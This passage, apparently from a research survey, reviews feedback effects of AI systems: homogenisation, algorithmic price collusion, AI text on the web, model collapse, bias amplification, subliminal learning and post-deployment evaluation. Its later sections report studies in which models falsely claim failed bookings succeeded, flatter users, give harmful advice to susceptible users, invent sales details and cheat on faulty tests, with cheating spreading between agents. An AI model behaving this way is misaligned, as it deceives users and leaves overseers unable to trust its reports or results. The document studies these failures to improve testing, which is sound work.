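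The effect depends on how people use the model. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) found, in 6,875 essays, that AI help improved quality but made some features of the essays' structure more alike. With a different prompt, the same model made the structure more varied. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) are less optimistic about fixing the problem with prompts. Their review, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, finds that models asked to write from a particular group's perspective often give only its average view or a stereotype of it.

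Early sameness may also fade. According to *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, people who made images with AI contributed more new ideas than those who didn't. After the image generator Midjourney came out, a small group supplied most of the new ideas, but more people contributed them once open-source tools were available. The people who adopted AI may have been more inventive anyway, so the tools may not have caused the whole difference.

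People already copied from textbooks, search results and successful rivals before they had AI. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno note that AI advice could increase variety by giving people access to information they previously lacked. An experiment that compares AI help with no help can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of getting any suggestions at all. It needs another group that gets suggestions from people or an ordinary web search.

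### High prices without an agreement

Pricing programs can do harm by reacting to each other. Suppose two petrol stations each earn €600 a day at competitive prices and €1,000 when both charge high prices. A station that undercuts the other for a day earns €1,500, a gain of €500. If its rival responds by cutting prices too, both earn €600 until prices recover, so each day of retaliation costs the first station €400. Two days of retaliation cost it €800, more than it gained by undercutting. If both stations expect this, prices can stay high without any agreement, which economists call tacit collusion.

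Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple pricing programs can learn to collude by trial and error. Each program kept estimating how profitable each price was, given the prices in the previous round. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tried another at random. Nobody instructed the programs to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate. In markets with two programs, profits typically ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and then both gradually returned to high prices.

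The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. At one price change a day, 500,000 rounds would take almost 1,400 years, although a company could train its program in a simulation first. Language models are much quicker. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer told programs based on GPT-4 to seek long-run profit, without mentioning collusion. Prices rose above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. How high they went depended on small differences in the instructions, so a company could cause high prices without intending to.

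The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often and how quickly each station adjusted its prices. Stations with no local competitor didn't raise their margins after apparently adopting the software. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted it. An early version of the study put that increase at 28%. Weaker competition fits this pattern better than improved demand prediction does, because better prediction should also have helped stations without competitors. However, the study couldn't observe how the software set prices.

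Human managers can do the same thing. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) describes how petrol companies in Perth, Australia, came to raise prices together on Thursdays, following BP's lead and without any known agreement. A pricing program should therefore be compared with human sellers in the same market, not with perfect competition. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2021) makes that comparison in a laboratory. In markets with two sellers, prices tended to be higher when more of the sellers were algorithms. With three sellers, algorithms weakened competition only if most of the sellers used them and the human sellers were inexperienced.

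Courts and legislators have mostly dealt with companies that share pricing software or data. In August 2025, a US appeals court ruled that hotels in Las Vegas had not broken antitrust law merely by licensing the same pricing software. The guests who sued were no longer arguing that the hotels had pooled confidential information. In November 2025, the US Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The settlement would stop the company from using competitors' private data to set current rents and allow it to train models only on private data at least a year old. New York banned landlords from coordinating rents through such software in 2025, and a California law on shared pricing algorithms took effect in January 2026. These measures may do little about programs like those in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, which shared no software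 vendor or private data and learned to keep prices high by watching each other's prices.

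## Checking the effect on information sources and on later models

A model can influence later models when people publish its output on the web and developers collect that text as training data. AI answers may also draw readers away from the sites that supplied the information.

### How much of the web contains AI text

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had generated or edited. The share was close to zero before 2022. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The estimate comes from 5.1 million pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that developers use to train models.

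Software that detects AI text makes many mistakes, so the researchers couldn't just count the pages it flagged. They first ran their detectors on pages from before 2022, where almost every flag had to be a false alarm. The main detector flagged 4.5% of the pages written only in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. They then tested the detectors on text they knew language models had written. The main detector caught about 72% of this text in English, but only 36% in other languages.

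The basic correction is:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a detector flags 21% of pages, catching 72% of AI-written pages and wrongly flagging 5% of human-written ones. The true share of AI-written pages is then (21 − 5)/(72 − 5), or about 24%. If the detector caught only 36% of AI-written pages, the true share would be about 52%. The researchers' model is more elaborate, with separate false-alarm rates for different kinds of page, but it uses a single detection rate for all non-English text, measured on the output of models from around 2023. The estimates for other languages are therefore less certain than those for English.

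AI text is spread very unevenly. It appears on 33% of English-only pages and 17% of pages with no English. The share is 29.5% on .com sites but about 6% on American government and university sites. It is 27.5% on the sites that other sites link to least and 11.6% on the most central ones, so someone who mostly visits well-known sites probably sees less AI text than the overall figure suggests. The study leaves out very short pages and anything behind a login, and therefore much of social media.

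The 24% covers old and new pages together. Visokay and colleagues cite research by the company Graphite, which found that AI's share of newly published English articles stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. Even so, the overall share keeps rising as long as new pages contain more AI text than old ones.

### What AI answers do to the sites they draw on

Google puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above some of its search results. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), about 18% of searches produced one. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. About 1% of visits to pages with a summary led to a click on a source the summary cited.

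If the summaries caused the whole gap, websites lost about 1.3 clicks per 100 searches, or 8% of their clicks from search. At the same rates, they would lose 47% if every results page had a summary. But the study only observed what people did, and Google doesn't choose at random which searches get a summary. It may add them mostly to simple questions, which people often stop pursuing after seeing the results page. Google could measure the summaries' effect by withholding them from a random sample of searches and comparing the clicks.

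Wikipedia allows a rough comparison, because AI search summaries reached its English readers before its German and French ones. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) reports the search traffic for about 500,000 articles in English and German. Average monthly visits per English article fell by 16%, from 4,222 in the five months before the summaries arrived in May 2024 to 3,559 in the eight months after. The German average fell by 11%. If English traffic would otherwise have fallen at the German rate, the summaries reduced it by about 5%. A similar comparison with French produces the same estimate.

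However, a few very popular articles dominate these averages. Traffic to the median article fell by 14% in English and 13% in German. In the French comparison, it fell by 15% in English and 18% in French. The raw figures are therefore weak evidence of harm to a typical article. They also don't measure how much traffic Wikipedia lost to chatbots, because people use chatbots in all three languages.

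Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, tracked browsing on American desktop computers. People visited another website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. This gap overstates the loss to websites, since many people open ChatGPT for tasks, such as drafting a letter, for which they would never have used a search engine. Sites that depend on advertising received a smaller share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's, while reference and technical sites received a larger share.

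Households used ordinary search engines less after they took up ChatGPT, but people who adopt a new tool may be changing their habits anyway. A better test came when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to people without accounts. Existing users then used ChatGPT more, but their use of ordinary search engines did not detectably change overall, although it fell in households that had previously searched little.

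Lost visits matter most where readers also write the content. On Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's questions in public. If a programmer asks a chatbot instead, neither the question nor the answer appears on the site, and other AI developers can't train models on them. A fall in the number of questions would be ambiguous, because the chatbot might only be answering routine ones that the site had already answered many times. Tracking how many new problems get a correct public answer would be more informative.

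### Why a model trained on its own output loses variety

Researchers use the term model collapse for a loss of variety or accuracy in models trained over generations on model output. A simple experiment shows how it can happen:

1. Draw 100 values from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those values most probable.
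3. Draw 100 values from the new curve, discard the old ones and fit again.

The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. It is slightly too small on average, because the values are closer overall to their own mean than to the true mean. With n values, the expected variance is (n − 1)/n times the variance of the curve they came from, so with 100 values the variance shrinks by an average of 1% per generation. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

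A few runs with unusually high variance raise that average. In a typical run, only about 13% of the variance is left. Correcting the 1% error wouldn't prevent this. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) studies a version in which the true mean is known, so the expected variance stays exactly right. It proves that the variance still almost certainly shrinks towards zero, while very rare runs with enormous variance keep the average up.

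Unusual values disappear first. In the original distribution, about one value in 22 is more than 2 away from the mean. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean does not change, only about one in 1,000 is that far away. In *Nature* in 2024, Shumailov and colleagues described the same pattern in generative models. According to the summary of their account in *Context Collapse* (2026), a model first loses rare events and later produces only a narrow range of outputs.

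Variance is lost more slowly when samples are larger. With a million values per generation instead of 100, the expected variance would fall by only 0.01% over 100 generations. Xu and colleagues show that the error in the mean also stays limited if each generation draws enough extra data. For example, if each sample is twice as large as the last, the squared error never exceeds twice that of the first model.

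Loss of variance alone is therefore rarely a practical worry, but a model can lose variety in other ways. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained an image model on 32,768 real pictures, then trained each later model only on the previous model's output. The early models made new images, but within several generations the models could only copy pictures from their training data. The images had gathered into many tight clusters, although their overall spread had hardly changed, so a variance check could have missed the problem.

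### What changes when developers keep or add real data

These experiments discard all earlier data in every generation, which developers have little reason to do. In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that, for a simple kind of prediction model, the error stays limited if developers keep the old data and add each model's output to it.

The bell curve example shows why. Suppose the pool starts with 100 real values and gains 100 generated ones each round. If the real values count as the first batch, the tenth batch makes up a tenth of the pool when it is added, so its random error moves the mean a tenth as far as it would alone. The squared errors add up to at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64 times the squared error of the first model. The model therefore gets somewhat worse and then levels off, but it never recovers.

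To improve, the model needs new real data. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) study a data pool that gains a mixture of real and generated values each round, when nobody can tell them apart. For each round, they calculate the new real data's share of the whole pool. They prove that the model approaches the truth if and only if the sum of these shares grows without limit. When each round adds a batch of the same size, any fixed proportion of real data in the batches is enough, and the proportion can even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough.

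The speed is another matter. The table shows how much larger the pool must become to halve the squared error in the mean:

| Generated share of each new batch | Growth needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| Under 50% | 2 times, as with real data alone |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | 10¹⁵ times |
| 100% | Impossible, since the error never falls below its starting level |

When most of the new data are generated, a tool that could identify them would be very valuable. If 90% to 95% of a million values were generated, removing those would improve accuracy as much as having about a thousand times more real data.

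We can't look up the web's 24% share of generated text in this table. The theorem concerns the generated share of newly collected text, which is probably higher than 24%, and it assumes that all the generated text comes from the developer's own latest model. Developers also select their training text instead of taking the web as it is.

Turgeman and Tirer found a similar pattern with an image generator. The generator improved on its first version whenever its training pool gained some real pictures, but it improved more slowly when a larger share of the pictures was generated. When that share was large, it eventually stopped improving, which the theorem doesn't predict. They suggest that their simple training method or small model may be responsible.

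Hardt reaches a matching condition for language models by assuming unlimited data, which removes sampling error. Under that assumption, a model trained only on its own output doesn't change. The damage in the bell-curve experiment therefore comes entirely from the limited sample.

His result also shows that keeping all earlier text slows the correction of early errors. Suppose a word should follow a phrase 2% of the time, but the first model uses it only 1% because its training text was unrepresentative. Each new batch is 10% real text and 90% output from the latest model. If developers train only on the newest batch, each round removes a tenth of the remaining gap between the model's rate and the correct one, so the gap halves after seven rounds. If they keep all earlier text, and the initial text was the size of one batch, halving the gap takes about 1,500 rounds, because each new batch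 is a smaller share of the pool than the one before.

Keeping old training data protects a model from sampling error but also preserves the mistakes in old model output. These mistakes may be the greater risk for developers with very large datasets. Developers who know where their text came from can avoid the trade-off by keeping the old human writing and discarding the old model output.

### Where accumulation fails

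In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) prove that accumulation works for a wide range of models if their predictions change smoothly as their parameters change. They also construct models for which it fails. In one example, all the real values lie between 0 and 1. The first model fits them very well but gives a tiny probability to values between 2 and 3. When it generates new data, at least one value has about a one-in-five chance of landing there. The next model can then fit the data better by placing a very narrow spike of probability on that stray value, so a substantial share of its output is wrong, even though all the real data are still in its training set.

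The researchers call these examples artificial and doubt that such a failure could happen without the abrupt behaviour they built in. They believe that neural networks mostly meet their smoothness conditions, at least approximately. The examples still show that keeping the original data is not always enough.

Model-generated labels can also cause a failure before anyone fits the final model. Developers with thousands of variables often keep only those that seem related to the outcome. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports an experiment on a public dataset with measurements of 4,088 genes for only 71 samples. Each model labelled the data for its successor, and the researchers used each generation's labels to select genes. The selection drifted away from the genes they would have chosen using the real labels. Fitting the final model to real labels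 didn't fix this, because some useful genes had already been dropped. Accumulating data can prevent the problem only if the combined labels still rank the useful variables above the others. If the labels have reversed that ranking, a larger sample can't correct it.

*Context Collapse* reports a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. The apparent conflict with the reassuring theorems arises because, as Barzilai and Shamir explain, the synthetic data in this proof come from a fixed source that is worse than the real one, not from a model that is itself being retrained.

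Suppose we want to estimate an average whose true value is 0, using data with a variance of 1, but 0.1% of the data come from a source whose average is 1. The estimate will be biased by 0.001 however much data we collect. The typical random error also falls to 0.001 at a million values, so collecting far more brings little benefit. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, by contrast, the generated data improve as the model that generates them does.

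The real web has some of both. New models are better than old ones, but the old ones' mistakes stay online. Researchers also use "model collapse" to mean several different things, including growing error, vanishing variance and slower improvement. A developer who accepts all of these theorems still needs to find out which problem, if any, affects their model. The most useful test is to compare successive versions on text written entirely by people, with separate results for rare subjects and less common languages.

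### When feedback amplifies a bias

A model's accuracy can improve while its training data become more biased. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) imagine 300 photographs of women in hospital clothes, 200 labelled "nurse" and 100 labelled "doctor", with nothing in the pictures to distinguish the two. A model makes the fewest mistakes by labelling every woman "nurse". If it labels 300 new photographs this way and they are added to the training data, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. The network in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces exaggerated a small human bias for the same reason.

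A model that instead labelled two thirds of the new pictures "nurse" at random would leave the share at 67%. It would also be right less often, about 56% of the time instead of 67%. Taori and Hashimoto call a training method faithful if the bias in a model's outputs stays close to the bias in its training data. They prove a limit on how far feedback can amplify the bias:

total amplification ≤ δ × (m + k)/m

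Here δ (delta) is the largest gap between the model's bias and that of its training data, m is the number of new examples that people label each round, and k is the number that the model labels. The limit is 2δ if the model labels half of the new examples and 5δ if it labels 80%.

They tested this in three experiments:

- **Recognising animals and objects.** Half of the pictures showed dogs. After about 90 rounds, the share that the model called dogs had risen by 0.8 percentage points when it labelled 80% of new pictures, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. Its accuracy improved, because it had more data.
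- **Describing what people are doing.** For activities that the dataset associated with women, such as cooking, 70% of the labels were female. The first model already said "female" 90% of the time, so δ was about 20 points and the formula set no useful limit. After 16 rounds the figure was 97% with 80% model labels and 95% with half. Activities associated with men became more male.
- **Completing sentences.** A small language model, GPT-2, wrote 80% of the new text. When it searched for the most probable sentence, the average number of quotation marks in its output, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 2.5 to 5.7. When it chose words at random according to their probabilities, leaving out the least likely ones, the number rose only from 0.4 to 0.6.

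The search method exceeded the theoretical limit in the third experiment, which is possible because the method doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. It also reduced the toxicity of the model's output from 14.5% to 11.5%. Feedback tends to push a model further in whichever direction the model already departs from its data, so it can reduce undesirable traits as well as amplify them.

A developer can therefore get an early warning from the first model alone. If 70% of the training labels are female and the model predicts "female" 90% of the time, its labels shouldn't go into the next training set uncorrected. Taori and Hashimoto also trained the language model for much longer, until it fitted its training text very closely. This cut the final number of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8, but the model wrote less coherently and copied more of its training data.

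The experiments assume that people label a fixed share of the new data and that every model output goes back into the pool. In practice, people choose which outputs to publish. They may remove obvious mistakes or prefer outputs that match their own stereotypes.

### What screening the training data can miss

Developers can filter generated text before they train on it, but a trait can pass from one model to another through text that seems unrelated to it. Researchers reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes the experiment, in which the researchers gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it generate data unrelated to owls. They filtered the data for correct format, then used it to train a "student", which was a copy of the model they had made the teacher from. The student also came to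 prefer owls.

The effect disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that it depends on their shared starting point rather than on a hidden message about owls that any model could learn from the data. When the two models start with the same internal numbers, imitating the teacher on any subject probably moves the student's numbers in the direction that produced the teacher's preference. The same effect appeared with images, computer code and written-out reasoning.

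A preference for owls is harmless, but the student model could pick up a harmful trait in the same way. Checking the content of each training text would turn up nothing to remove. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

Unlike model collapse, subliminal learning takes only one round of training and needn't make the student less capable. Xie and Hu list as an open question whether a trait would survive several rounds. Developers can record which model generated each training text and avoid using output from a closely related model whose behaviour they don't trust. They can also train a small copy of the student on the data and test how it behaves, since they may not be able to detect a trait by reading the data.

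## Testing models that act for approval or alongside other agents

Developers also train models on people's approval, which can produce harmful behaviour that was not in any training text. A model may pass its content checks and still behave differently once customers or users decide which answers count as successes, or once its input includes examples of other AI agents taking shortcuts without consequences.

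### Training on the messages an audience prefers

Suppose a shop's model writes two descriptions of each product, customers pick the one they prefer, and the shop trains the model on the winners. At first, 5% of descriptions contain an attractive invented detail, and customers choose a description with one over a description without one 60% of the time. About 6% of the winners then contain an invention. If each new model reproduces the mix it was trained on, the share reaches 25% after ten rounds. The false claims spread even though nobody asked for them, because customers can't spot them and the training doesn't penalise them.

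El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a single round of such training. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people, who each read two messages on the same subject and chose one. The researchers trained each model on the majority's choices and, in some runs, also on the reasons the audience gave. Another model then checked new messages for harmful content by comparing them with the source material.

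The study's summary pairs 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and 7.5% more engagement on social media with 188.6% more disinformation. No one bought anything, however. The gains are wins against the untrained model, so 7.5% means that the trained model won 57.5% of contests instead of half. The harms are relative increases from low starting rates, as these results from the runs that used the audience's reasons show:

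| Task and model | Contests won | Harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresented product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The sales result is weak. The 6.3% gain in sales and the 14.0% increase in deception come from different training runs, and in the run with the sales gain, deception rose by only 5.7%. The researchers ran the checking model three times on 1,024 pitches, and it flagged 18, 26 and 26 before training and 28, 26 and 26 after, so nearly all of the 14.0% increase comes from the single count of 18. The social media result for Qwen is much clearer, with 16 to 18 posts flagged before training and 48 to 50 after. Llama's disinformation fell, but Llama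 still produced more than Qwen did after training.

The results also depend on how the simulated audience is described. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, education and income instead of by biography, the trained models still won more contests. Misrepresentation rose by 18% on average and populist rhetoric by 19%, but election disinformation showed no average change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 6%.

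Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost the same share as in the simulation. This check covered only the pitches' appeal. Real customers might return a product that didn't match its description, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users could penalise invented information. Training a model on randomly chosen winners would also have helped separate the effect of approval from that of extra training.

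### Treating susceptible users differently

An average score can hide serious harm to a small group of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to make a booking with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

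In another task, users discussed personal problems. The researchers gave the model notes about each user's character and made 2% of users reward it for endorsing harmful wishes. The model learned to give harmful advice to those users and sensible advice to everyone else. For example, the researchers twice sent it the same message from a chef who kept shouting at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the model praised him for recognising the harm and offered to help him find its causes. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

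If a developer checked 50 conversations with randomly chosen users, there would be a 36% chance that none involved the susceptible 2%. A larger sample would include some of them, but the average rate of harmful advice would still be only about 2%. If the test left out the notes about users, even a million conversations might not reveal the harmful advice. This model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

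The researchers tried to prevent the problem by adding examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of making them. It told someone considering a film festival pass that reading subtitles could be tiring.

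All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward bad advice. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn from such ratings, but not how many real people would give them. Williams and colleagues also found that models were slightly worse at identifying susceptible users in some settings with subtler clues.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

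Something similar happened with real users in 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an updated GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Three days later it began restoring the earlier version. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. The company thought these ratings had probably contributed to the sycophancy, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and the company didn't report an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

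Before the release, the model did well on fixed tests of its behaviour, and people in a small trial liked it, but some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems. It released the model because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was a poor check on this update because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings OpenAI had used in training. A model that had learned to flatter people for a thumbs-up would do well in both. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the trial results looked good.

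OpenAI then trained its next major model, GPT-5, with a score that penalised sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 for sycophancy on a fixed set of messages, down 64% from GPT-4o's 0.145. In early trials with real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. A fixed test can therefore be useful if it measures the right behaviour. But if OpenAI used the same scoring method in training and in these tests, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the method detects.

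Testers also need to break results down by subject. In a 2026 study that Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations where people asked its Claude models for personal guidance. The rate was 25% when the subject was relationships and 38% when it was spirituality.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Other agents can change a model's behaviour without any further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one automated test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code to pass that test, which its instructions forbade.

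Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier code, which labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when this record was still empty, 33% of the agents in teams cheated.

It would be easy to conclude that teamwork made the agents less honest. But the team instructions also contained a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid varied this sentence separately, it accounted for the difference:

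| Agent | Sentence about acceptance | Record | Cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | No | None | 7% |
| In a team | Yes | Empty | 33% |
| Alone | Yes | Empty | 44% (30 of 68) |
| In a team | No | Empty | 6% (4 of 68) |

Seeing a teammate succeed by cheating also made agents more likely to cheat. In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. That comparison may exaggerate the effect, because some problems may have tempted whole teams more than others. In a later experiment with planted records, adding one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%, and from 9% to 86% for an older model, GPT-4.1.

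Rejecting cheats only partly deterred later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. These agents may have learned how to cheat from the record, as well as inferring from it that cheating was permitted. Warnings worked better if they came early. After an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat was unlabelled in the record, and 82% did if it was labelled as accepted.

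Cheating didn't always spread. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no warnings, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds on one problem. On another problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments and reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

This ranking of models may not hold elsewhere. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) also found that cheating can pass between agents through shared work, but in its experiments an earlier Claude model often copied the cheating and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost never did. In addition, all of Vaid's problems contained a faulty test, so the percentages don't show how often agents would cheat on ordinary work, where most tests are presumably sound.

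### Putting the audience and other agents into the test

A useful test has to include whatever rewards or influences the model after release. The shop with the product descriptions could leave one copy of its model unchanged, train a second on the descriptions that customers prefer, and give a third the same amount of training on descriptions chosen at random. If false claims increase only in the copy trained on customers' choices, approval is the likely cause. If they increase equally in both trained copies, the extra training is probably responsible.

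The shop should repeat the training several times before drawing a conclusion. In the earlier example, one round raised the share of descriptions with an invented detail from 5% to just under 6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level, the shop would need to check about 9,000 descriptions from each copy. After ten rounds, the share is 25%, and about 50 descriptions from each copy would be enough. Several rounds are also more realistic if the shop plans to retrain the model every month.

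The simulated customers need to respond to what the model does, for example by asking follow-up questions or returning a product. If the deployed model will have notes about its customers, the test model needs them too. The shop should report results separately for customers who are easily persuaded. Testing the final model on an audience not used in its training also helps, since El and Zou found different harms with different audiences.

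The shop should measure false claims separately from sales, because in a combined score higher sales could hide an increase in deception. Checkers can compare each description with the manufacturer's specifications, without seeing which version customers preferred. For a booking assistant, they would check that the reservation exists in the booking system, because the assistant's message and the customer's rating could both be wrong. If the developer later trains the model to do well on one of these checks, the developer needs another check that it hasn't used in training.

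For a team of agents, the equivalent comparison is the same model working alone with the same instructions. Otherwise, the developer could mistake the effect of one sentence in the instructions for the effect of teamwork, an error that Vaid's first two experiments could have led to. The developer can then show agents an empty record, a record of honest work or a record with an accepted cheat, and give them a new task to see whether any cheating continues. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, even though that problem's record was empty. The rate was 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so starting a new conversation between tasks may prevent much of the carry-over.

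## Measuring the effects before and after release

To measure a model's effect, an evaluator has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the model, or with a different one. Boeken and colleagues define the deployment effect as the average outcome with the model in use minus the average outcome without it, and the retraining effect as the average outcome with a new version minus the average with the current one. An evaluator can observe only one side of each comparison, because a school, for example, can't both use a model and not use it for the same students at the same time.

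A dashboard that tracks accuracy doesn't show what would have happened without the model. Suppose a model labels 100 students as high risk and predicts that 70 of them will graduate. If 70 do, the dashboard shows a perfect match, whatever effect the label had. Perhaps the same 70 would have graduated without it. Perhaps only 60 would have, and the label led to extra help that made the difference for ten. Or perhaps 75 would have, and the label discouraged five.

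Few developers seem to evaluate their models after deployment. Boeken and colleagues cite a review that found hardly any post-deployment evaluations of the medical AI devices American regulators approved from 2015 to 2020.

### Simulating the effects before release

Before release there are no outcomes to compare, so a developer can only simulate them. She, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *FairSense*, present a tool that does this in four steps:

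1. The developer supplies data on a population and a rule for how each decision changes it. For a lender, the rule might add 8 to 20 points to a borrower's credit score after repayment and subtract points after a default.
2. The tool runs the model on the population, applies the rule and repeats. The rule is partly random, so the tool generates many possible histories, until their average is fairly precise.
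3. It does the same with other settings, such as a different lending policy or a larger penalty for default.
4. It fits a regression to estimate how much of the variation in unfairness comes from each setting. This is called sensitivity analysis.

The last step is the most useful because developers rarely know the true rule. In the lending simulation, which covered 768 combinations of settings, the choice of lending policy accounted for 77% of the variation and the penalty for default for only about 1%. In a policing simulation, the share of crimes that police discover outside the predicted hot spots accounted for 69% of the variation. A police department could conclude that it should measure this share first.

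However, these percentages depend on the range of values the developer tries. Suppose unfairness is the sum of two quantities. If one varies from 0 to 10 and the other from 0 to 1, the first accounts for 99% of the variation. If both vary from 0 to 10, each accounts for half. FairSense added at most 20 points to a credit score for a repaid loan, whereas Liu and colleagues assumed 75, so score changes might matter more over a wider range.

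The choice of measure matters too. She and colleagues conclude that a lender that maximises profit is fairer in the long run than one that equalises true positive rates. But their main measure is the largest increase in the gap between groups' approval rates, compared with the gap at the start, so a lender whose gap grows from 30 points to 31 scores better than one whose gap grows from 5 to 10.

She and her colleagues did not check their simulations against real events, and they say that doing so would be very difficult and ethically questionable. They point out that their results agree with earlier theoretical work on lending and policing, but this is weak evidence about the real world because that work makes many of the same assumptions. Starting from real records, as the Baltimore policing simulation did, solves only part of the problem, because researchers still have to assume how people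 respond.

### Comparing people with and without the model

The best time to measure a model's effect is at release, when its owner can give it to a random half of users or places. If everyone must eventually get it, the owner can release it to places in random order and compare those that have it with those still waiting. This staggered rollout is fairer to the places that wait, but the comparison ends when the last of them gets the model. To detect slow effects, the owner needs a holdout group of people or places that go without the model for as long as the comparison lasts.

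The owner should also run the model on the holdout group without showing anyone the results. Researchers can then compare only the flagged students in each group, which requires a much smaller trial. Suppose 90% of students graduate, the model flags one student in ten, and help raises flagged students' chance of graduating from 70% to 75%. The overall graduation rate then rises by only half a percentage point. A trial comparing all students would need about 55,000 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level. A trial comparing only flagged students would need about 1,250 of them in each group, so about 12,500 students in each group overall.

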